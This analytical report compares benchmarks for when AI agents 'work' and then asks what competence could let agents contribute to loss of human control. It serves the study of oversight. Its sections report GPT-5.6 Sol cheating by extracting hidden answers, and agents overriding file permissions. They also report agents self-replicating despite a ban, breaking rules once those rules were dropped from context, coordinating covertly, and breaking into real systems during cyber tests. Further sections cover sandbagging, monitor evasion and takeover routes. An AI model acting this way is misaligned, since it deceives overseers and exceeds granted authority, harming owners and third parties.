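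### How new is a new obstacle?

Whether an obstacle is new to a model depends on what the model's developer trained it on, which outsiders can't see. ARC Prize therefore withholds most of its games. It has published 25, uses 55 others for its own tests and reserves another 55 for competitions. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, also rules out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Outsiders can inspect a scaffold, but they can't check whether a developer has trained its model on thousands of similar games.

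Even if developers did this, their models still worked out the rules of games they hadn't seen. But the practice would make it less certain that the skill carries over to obstacles unlike the games.

Published fault-injection tests are harder to keep new. Kaynar, Iannillo, Zhu, Tian and their respective colleagues all released their code, so others can check the results, but developers can also train agents on the same faults. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate fresh variations by renaming fields, reordering responses and changing how often faults occur. This prevents agents from memorising particular answers, but the types of fault, such as timeouts, stay the same.

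Recovery from unfamiliar obstacles is awkward to use in a legal definition because the same obstacle can be unfamiliar to one model and routine for the next. Passing a given test in 2026 might not show the same ability as passing it in 2028. A limit on training compute also doesn't restrict what a developer trains on, so a developer could use more of the permitted compute to train a model in recovery.

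### Is an agent that cannot recover just a script?

A script is a program that follows steps its author fixed in advance. Lassiter and Bent recount an older distinction in AI research between systems that reason about their surroundings and purely reactive systems. The reactive ones match conditions to responses and can act only in situations their designers considered beforehand. By analogy, an agent differs from a script because it can recover when it meets an obstacle nobody planned for. If a language model succeeds only when everything goes as expected, its owner could in principle write the expected steps as a script and run it more cheaply.

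A model can do more on an ordinary day than the analogy suggests. It can read a thousand differently worded complaints and send each to the right department, even if it fails whenever the email server is down. A script that did this would be hard to write. Where only 2% of jobs go wrong, agent B from the first example is almost as useful as agent A. Firms can also make surprises rarer by keeping file formats and software versions fixed. Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be very reliable within a narrow range of conditions.

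But unfamiliar obstacles that are rare at each step become likely over a long job. If every step has an independent 2% chance of an obstacle, a job of 100 steps has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Assuming several obstacles do no more harm than one, agent A would complete 73% of such jobs and agent B 31%. A definition of "working" can therefore leave out recovery for short, routine jobs but has to include it for long ones.

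### Working around an obstacle or stopping to ask

An agent without access to a file can look for the information elsewhere or report the problem. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that met a locked file gave a correct answer in 6.6% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78.1%. The success rate would rise to at most 84.7% if a person granted access after every honest report and the agent then always finished the job. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether the definition of a working agent allows human help.

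Benchmarks differ in how they score an agent that stops. Kaynar and colleagues count stopping with an honest report as a failure, though a better one than a false answer, while Zhu and colleagues count stopping as a success when the task has become impossible. Recovery ratios from the two experiments therefore aren't directly comparable.

Working around an obstacle can also mean ignoring a restriction. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the locked-file tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. The recovery ratio counts unlocking a file as a success whether it was locked by accident or to keep the agent out. The owner would welcome the repair in the first case, but in the second it would be a breach, as it was when agents in other tests got past security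 barriers.

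## Do the four criteria agree on which systems work?

The four criteria usually agree on which of two models is better when the models are far apart in ability, but they disagree widely about which models count as working. The table compares eleven models on METR's horizons, the Remote Labor Index, several trials of unsupervised running, and the ARC-AGI-3 games as a test of recovery. A dash marks a missing score.

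| Model | 50% horizon | Automation rate | Scaffold for the freelance projects | Running alone | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min (Jul 2025) | 2.1% (Oct 2025) | Original | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (Aug 2025) | 1.7% (Oct 2025) | Original | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min (Dec 2025) | 3.8% (by Jul 2026) | Original | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h (Mar 2026) | 4.2% (Feb 2026) | Claude Cowork | – | – |
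| GPT-5.6 Sol | No settled figure (Jun 2026) | – | – | No revenue in 24 hours | 7.8% (Jul 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% (Jul 2026) | Claude Code with a critic | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | $11,182 on Vending-Bench 2 | 30.2% (Jul 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 20.8% (Oct 2026) | Not stated | $15,515 on Vending-Bench 2 | 99.9% (Sep 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 21.3% (Oct 2026) | Not stated | – | – |
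| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 41.3% (Nov 2026) | Not stated | 69.6% of workdays (Dec 2026) | 97.7% (Nov 2026) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | – | 55.4% of workdays (Dec 2026) | 99.1% (Nov 2026) |

The workdays come from ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour days in which an agent must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20% of the days.

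No model in the table has all four scores. The four with individual horizons have no scores in the last two columns, so the table can't show directly whether a model with a long horizon also recovers well. Horizons and automation rates put those four models in the same order, except that Grok 4 and GPT-5 swap places. The swap means little, because Grok 4 completed five of the 240 projects and GPT-5 completed four.

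The criteria disagree much more about which models count as working. All four models meet a one-hour horizon, but none reaches a 10% automation rate. The criteria also differ on how much the models improved. The horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* implies an increase from nine completed projects to ten.

### How much of the difference comes from the tests

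Some of these gaps come from changes in the tests. The horizons in the table grow by a factor of 5.3 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, but METR measured the two models on different task collections. With GPT-5's result on the newer collection, the factor is 3.4. METR (2026) also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

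GPT-5.6 Sol has no settled horizon because it cheated too often. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Counting these attempts as successes would credit the model with work that no client would accept.

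Some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% on the freelance projects may also come from the set-up, since Fable 5 had a critic and a budget five times the original $30 per project.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the scaffold, but changing the scaffold doesn't always matter this much. When Scale Labs ran the same model on 82 tasks from early-stage drug discovery, it scored 68.7% under the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 65.4% under OpenAI's own Codex. The reported margins of error are about two points each, so the results are close.

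The choice of tasks can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional work with checkable results. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists GPT-5.5 at 21.1% to 24.0% under three scaffolds and Fable 5 at 22.0% under one, so which system leads depends on the scaffold.

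### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

If one underlying ability determined every score, the four criteria would rank all models the same way and differ only in the minimum level of that ability they require. If several separate abilities mattered, a model could meet one criterion and fail another, while a second model of equal overall competence did the reverse.

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that were tested on several. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks.

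A single scale is useful only if the benchmarks largely agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum, called the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for very hard mathematics to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest.

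Most of what remains after removing this component is indistinguishable from noise, but a second component has borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. GPT-5 is among the five lowest.

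This matters for locating a floor because the leftover component separates models that are relatively good at acting from models that are relatively good at reasoning. A simple formula shows the effect. Let g be a model's general ability, s its specialisation in agentic work, w the weight a criterion gives to that specialisation, and t the score needed to pass. The model passes when

g + w × s ≥ t, or equivalently g ≥ t − w × s.

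Suppose t is 100 and w is 0.5. An unspecialised model (s = 0) needs a general ability of 100, while a model with s = 20 needs only 90. The criterion sets the same minimum general ability for all models only if they are equally specialised or w is zero.

Lee gives a recent case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra narrowly leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 narrowly leads on software benchmarks alone, 167 to 164.

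### Why the general factor may look stronger than it is

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch notes that the METR horizons in its data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Such a correlation is therefore much less useful than its size suggests to a regulator who has to decide which of this year's models are above a floor.

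Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size causes a similar problem. Larger models do better at most things, so an analysis that ignores size can find a dominant "ability" that largely reflects the number of parameters. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. Bigger models can therefore be better at both programming and recovering from errors even if these are separate abilities.

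The *ADELE technical blog* objects to the whole method, arguing that the number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes. Epoch's analysis, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The blog also calls it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are "jagged" (very uneven across tasks).

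The two claims can be partly reconciled. Scale Labs' leaderboards show Fable 5.1 solving 99.1% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 but completing 17.9% of freelance projects. A single ability could explain both results if the freelance projects demand more of it. A single ability less easily explains why models rank differently from one test to another. Gemini 3 Pro launched with leading scores on nineteen benchmarks, yet it completed only three freelance projects, fewer than GPT-5 or Grok 4. With so few successes, though, chance or a poorly suited scaffold could explain the result.

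Epoch offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want versatile models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics.

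In the contingent world, a developer could train a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at running unsupervised, so past scores would be a poor guide to that criterion's floor. The evidence doesn't settle which world we are in. It supports using general competence to sort models of different generations, but not to set a precise floor within a generation.

### Which abilities depend on which

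The criteria also overlap in what they require. An agent that makes progress alone for days in a changing environment must be able to recover from obstacles, because it will almost certainly meet one in that time. But an agent can recover from a failed search in a five-minute job and still lose track of a week-long one.

To reach a long horizon on METR's tasks, an agent has to find and fix its own mistakes, but it doesn't have to cope with a website that changes halfway through or a colleague who leaves out a password. Even an agent that runs unsupervised for a long time needs less of that kind of recovery when its environment doesn't change. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents work alone for up to weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The target program stays the same while the agent works, unlike the responsibilities in ORGWorld. Epoch AI's *The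 Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best MirrorCode score at 56%.

To succeed at open-ended work, an agent must judge its own output, an ability that METR's automatically scored tasks barely test. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks it used were too easy to find the limit of the model's abilities.

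Recovery may combine several abilities, since a model can be excellent at discovering rules by experiment but only moderately good at recognising when it should ask a question. GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it scored 65.3% on HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks a useful question. Muse Wonder 1.0 led that benchmark with 79.7%.

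Running time is also a poor predictor of success on professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports the same pass rate, 43.4%, for Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on a later version of the exam with 122 tasks, although Kimi's runs took about 61 hours in total and Opus 5.5's took about 177.

### All four, any one, or a floor for each

A definition of "working" could require an agent to pass all four criteria or any one of them, or it could report a separate floor for each. Suppose for the moment that general competence does lie on one scale, and let f₁ to f₄ be the floors for the four criteria. Then

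floor(all) = the largest of f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄
floor(any) = the smallest of f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how far apart these can be. The bars below are only illustrations.

| Criterion | Bar | Fable 5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 8 hours | No individual figure | Very probably passes |
| Open-ended work | 50% of freelance projects | 41.3% | Fails |
| Running alone | 50% of simulated workdays | 69.6% | Passes |
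| Unfamiliar obstacles | 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | 97.7% | Passes |

The horizon result is inferred from the 12 hours METR measured for the much older Opus 4.6 and the 27 hours Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models in November.

If an agent must pass all four criteria, Fable 5.2 is not a working agent, because it completed 99 freelance projects and needed 120. This rule suits a buyer who wants one system for every kind of work. It is a bad fit for a regulator, because a model that draws poor floor plans would not count as working even if it could run a company's software unsupervised for a day. A developer could also keep a capable model below the threshold by neglecting one ability.

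If passing any one criterion is enough, Fable 5.2 clearly works. So does Opus 4.6, on its estimated horizon alone, although it completed only ten freelance projects. This rule misses fewer capable agents, but a model only has to pass the most lenient test, and each added test is another chance to pass by mistake. If each of four tests wrongly passes 10% of the models that should fail it, and the errors are independent, the rule wrongly passes 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the models that should fail all four. Requiring a model to pass all four tests wrongly rejects more capable agents. If each test wrongly fails 10% of the models that should pass it, again independently, 34% of the models that should pass all four fail at least one.

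With a separate minimum for each criterion, Fable 5.2 counts as a working agent for a simulated workday and for unfamiliar games, but not yet for freelance projects in general. Setting separate minimums is the most defensible of the three rules because it doesn't assume that the abilities improve together, and because a later measurement can change one verdict without changing the others. It also shows when a test may be faulty. If a model got through most of a week of changing work alone but failed nearly every test of recovery, one of the tests would probably be measuring something other than what it was meant to.

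## What competence would an agent need to contribute to loss of human control?

The four criteria measure useful work, but an agent could fail some of them and still be dangerous. For example, an agent that draws poor floor plans might still be able to copy itself or weaken a safety check. The minimum competence for loss of control therefore needs its own definition of "working", under which an agent works if it can contribute materially to humans losing control of AI systems.

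*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "loss of control" only where regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This excludes ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, because the owner can usually stop the agent and restore a backup.

Researchers also use "loss of control" for smaller events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Stix and colleagues that ranks events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to stop). A deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is severe but short-lived, and strict loss of control is severe and lasting. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns deviations, so it is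 hard to judge how much more competence the severe and lasting cases would require.

### Four routes

Loss of control could come about in at least four ways, which demand different things of an agent and of the people around it.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What people must do or fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Get hold of its own model files, obtain computers, install itself and keep running | Guard the files and computers poorly |
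| Undermining its developer from within | Misuse access it already has without a monitor noticing | Give it access to important systems |
| Speeding up AI research | Do a large share of AI researchers' work | Build new models faster than they can check them |
| Gradual handover of decisions | Give answers that people trust | Stop checking the answers |

An agent that copies itself needs the most independence, because it has to keep running where nobody supplies it with tools or money and people may be trying to remove it. An agent that speeds up research needs great skill but doesn't have to disobey anyone. People could also lose control by gradually handing it over, which may not require an agent at all.

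### Copying itself

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), the scaffold's code and the software both need to run.

Some researchers break replication into parts and test each part separately. RepliBench, published in 2025, is the best-known suite of such tests. Uuk and colleagues read its results as evidence that the models of the time fell short of what replication requires. Pan and colleagues, also in 2025, used fewer but more complete scenarios and reported success, though they didn't demonstrate the whole process. Because the two studies support opposite conclusions, Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on replication as "speculative".

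Models have since improved on such tests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests use simplified tasks, and the institute keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse.

An agent that succeeds at individual tasks 60% of the time can still have a low chance of completing a process that requires several of them. Suppose replication required five tasks in a row, with independent outcomes and no retries. An agent with a 60% success rate on each task would replicate in about 8% of its attempts (0.6⁵). At 90% per task, it would replicate in about 59%. A model can therefore seem far from being able to replicate until shortly before it can.

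Shanghai AI Lab tested the whole process in July 2025. Three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 reportedly replicated in 0%, 40% and 100% of trials. The table lists those rates beside the lab's scores for the same models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises.

| Model | Replicated | GAIA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 6.7% | 84.8% |
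| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 40% | 13.3% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 100% | 24.8% | 84.2% |

Models with higher GAIA scores replicated more often, though the three hardly differed in skill at writing short programs. We would expect this if replication depends on carrying out a series of steps, but three models from one family, which also differ in training compute, aren't enough to establish it. The minimum competence needed also seems low, since the largest model failed three quarters of the GAIA tasks and still replicated every time.

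A later experiment from the same laboratory suggests an even lower minimum. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. When requests flooded in, the agent had to notice the overload and bring response times back down. Nobody told it to replicate, but adding copies of itself was the natural solution. Each model had ten trials. Qwen3 with eight billion parameters added at least one copy in eight trials when it reasoned at length first, and in nine when it didn't. Its GAIA score was about 13%, roughly the same as the mid-sized Qwen2.5's.

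The task was easy because the agent had permission to manage the cluster's machines, had operating manuals and past logs, and could create the copies with a standard administrative command. Nobody tried to stop it, and it didn't have to pay for anything. On a defended system, an agent would have to get past the protections on its own weights, obtain machines that someone else controls, and avoid detection for as long as it ran. Uuk and colleagues found no study in which an agent had kept itself running through a realistic series of such obstacles.

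The first of those obstacles applies only to some models. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, but an agent built on a closed model would have to steal its weights from the developer's computers. Replication can therefore be much harder for one agent than for another that is equally competent.

These experiments show that a weak model can copy itself when it is given the means to do so. They provide little evidence about how competent a model must be to take those means from someone who is guarding them.

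### Undermining a developer from within

AI companies use agents to write their code, run their experiments and test their models for safety. Without breaking into any system, an agent in that position could weaken a monitoring program or deliberately do slightly worse work on many pieces of safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the second possibility diffuse sandbagging and assesses it separately from other threats.

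How competent an agent must be to contribute to loss of control depends on how closely it is monitored. Crude sabotage can succeed if nobody reads the agent's work, but an agent needs considerable skill at concealment when a strong monitor reviews its every action. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on rogue deployments, in which agents run outside their developer's control, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. It also reports that monitors had a catch rate of over 80% in artificial scenarios.

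An agent can also exceed its authority without planning to. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with simulated office and technical jobs, such as sorting email or restoring a failed service. The agent could finish every job by permitted means. The experimenters varied whether the agent could still see its restrictions and whether it could take a forbidden action.

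Agents can lose track of their restrictions in ordinary use. When the record of a long job becomes too long for the model to read, the scaffold replaces it with a summary. The summary tends to preserve the goal and progress, but it can drop a rule such as "wait for the manager's approval". Ying and colleagues removed the rules to imitate this. They counted a run as a loss of control if the agent did something unauthorised that had a real effect within the simulation. Each cell of the table covers 300 runs across five models and six kinds of job.

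| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still in the record | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules missing from the record | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the middle column follow from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. When a forbidden action was available, the rate rose from 9.3% to 55% if the rules were missing. Making the job urgent had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available.

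Ying and colleagues repeated the test with ten other kinds of job, all urgent, and found violations in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. In four of these, they also gave the agents a summary that kept the rules, and again saw no violations. So shortening the record did no harm when the rules were kept, and a scaffold can prevent most of these failures, but not reliably all, by always preserving the rules. In the first six kinds of job, agents broke rules that were in their context in 9.3% of runs.

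The agents needed little skill to do this, because the forbidden action was one of their available tools. MiniMax-M2.7 broke the rules most often, in 92% of runs in the second group of jobs, although it was weaker than the leading models in the fault-injection tests. Under Ying and colleagues' definition, the minimum competence is therefore low, and many ordinary agents exceed it. But their definition doesn't require that people have trouble regaining control, and an agent that issues an unauthorised refund because it never saw the rule will probably stop when told to. On the scale of severity and persistence, most of these violations are deviations.

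### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, agents from several developers entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure whether a model can break into computers, and testers normally run them without the safeguards that make a released model refuse requests to do so. The agents were therefore supposed to attack targets, but only those within the test.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the AI Safety Newsletter *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR inferred that they mainly wanted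 to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

Some of the agents' actions came close to undermining the developer from within. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers on 19 July. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they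 had done. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

UK AISI testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Misconfiguration can't explain these actions, because the internet access was intentional. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models also acted against real targets in the institute's tests.

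These incidents are better evidence of competence than the replication experiments, because the outside systems were real and nobody had arranged for the agents to succeed. They also roughly indicate part of the minimum competence needed. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The finished model had a time horizon of about 12 hours and completed ten of the 240 freelance projects. This suggests that a model whose freelance work clients would nearly always have rejected could already get into an organisation's computers without permission.

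These intrusions are weaker evidence about lasting loss of control. The investigators did not describe any agent that people could not stop, and breaking into a system takes less competence than keeping control of it against defenders who know about the intrusion.

However, Anthropic did not notice the January case for about seven months, even though the agent made no effort to hide. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found the January case only in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. If monitoring has gaps this large, an agent may need less skill at concealment to undermine its developer than tests against a working monitor suggest.

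### Research too fast to check

AI could also weaken human control by doing what its developers ask. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and needs three months to check each one for dangerous abilities. If AI doubles the pace of development but not of checking, the next model is ready just as the check ends. At four times the original pace, two newer models exist by the time the first check ends, and both may have helped to build their successor. The company then has to slow down, shorten the checks or let AI do them.

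This route doesn't require an agent that can fully replace a researcher. AI can speed up research a good deal by taking over part of it, even if METR was right that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate whole projects lasting weeks.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the pace of AI development at Anthropic, which gave it extensive access to unpublished data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.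 More staff and computing power can also speed up development, so the doubled pace doesn't by itself show how much the agents contributed.

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code written to estimate how much coding agents contribute to researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Researchers do much besides coding, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model that Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and agents may write longer code for the same result. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

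Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Leading models seem to have come further on this route than on the other three, because developers are deliberately training them to do the work it requires.

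### Handing over decisions gradually

Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems resist or evade human oversight, from passive loss of control, a category they take from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are delegating too. The decisions become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively.

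An agent can contribute to loss of human control with little competence. Suppose a city receives 960 planning applications a week, and four officers divide the work, spending ten minutes on each application. The city buys a model that reads an application and recommends approval or refusal. The officers agree with nearly every recommendation, so the city keeps only one officer, who has time to check a quarter of the applications. Over several years the city adds rules that only the model applies consistently, and the officer can no longer explain why a particular application was refused. The city can still switch the model off, but then nobody could process 720 of the applications each week.

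The model in this example has no tools, does no planning and has no memory between applications. It would fail any definition of a working agent, and its recommendations don't have to be good, as long as people believe they are. The effect in a single planning office would be small, but the same process across courts, banks and ministries could cause a loss of control that is severe and hard to reverse. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of their assessment of the evidence, and the experiments on replication and rule-breaking provide no evidence about it. This route may require less competence than any other, and evidence about agents can't show how much it requires.

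### Being able and being inclined

An agent that can copy itself may never do so without good reason. Zhang and colleagues measured this tendency separately from the ability by counting how often an agent made more copies of itself than the overloaded service needed. They also ran a version in which the instructions forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources, a ban that conflicted with its task of restoring the service.

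| Model | Replicated | Made more copies than needed | Copies made in ten trials | Replicated despite the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 66 | – |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 44 | 90% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 100% |

The large Qwen2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally able to replicate, but Qwen2.5 always made too many copies and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A model can also be restrained in one test and not in another. Claude Sonnet 4 looked as restrained as Claude 3.7 Sonnet until the ban, which it broke in every trial. With only ten trials per model, these percentages are rough, but a difference between none and all ten is too large to be chance.

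Huang and colleagues build the distinction into a formula. They score a model on misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C) and the evasion of monitoring (E), using 29 tests, and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E.

Multiplying means that a score near zero on any factor keeps the total near zero. It also means that the capability needed to reach a given level of risk depends on the other two factors. If t is that level, a model reaches it when

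C ≥ t / (M × E).

If the level is 0.1 and the evasion score is 0.5, both invented numbers, a model with a strong misaligned motive (M = 0.8) reaches the level with a capability of 0.25, while one with a weak motive (M = 0.25) needs 0.8. A developer that trains its models badly or monitors them poorly therefore has to worry about much less capable models.

To check the score, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases where the agent could pursue a harmful aim while another model monitored it for misconduct. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved the aim without the monitor detecting the misconduct. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the correlation fell to 0.57 when each scenario counted separately. Capability alone didn't explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often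 than the similarly capable GPT-5.2. The researchers built the scenarios from the same qualities that the score measures, so the check isn't fully independent.

Training that raises an agent's competence can also change what it is inclined to do, and experiments have found changes in both directions. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models made unnecessary copies less often when they reasoned before acting. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning strengthened misaligned motives in the newer Qwen3.5 models. Both may be right, since the two teams measured different behaviour. Neither result supports a general rule that more competent models behave better or worse.

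At the end of 2025, UK AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate, or to hide their abilities from testers, without being told to. This is reassuring about the models it had tested, but a person can instruct an agent to copy itself or sabotage its developer, and anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it to comply. The minimum competence for loss of control must therefore be defined by what a model can do, because its inclinations can change after its developer has finished training it.

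### How far the evidence reaches

Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic assessment of this research in October 2026. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that theorists consider important for loss of control, such as replication, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", replication "speculative" and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible".

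The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" means that the studies point towards the property but have serious limitations, not that the property is improbable. None of the 19 studies, including METR's original time-horizon study, scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues also note the gap between completing programming tasks alone and carrying out something dangerous alone. Better evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, since nobody should let a model escape to find out whether it can.

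The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it predates the 2026 incidents. Those incidents have some of the realism the studies lacked, but not the controls that would show why the agents acted as they did.

METR's more recent *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models' character, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

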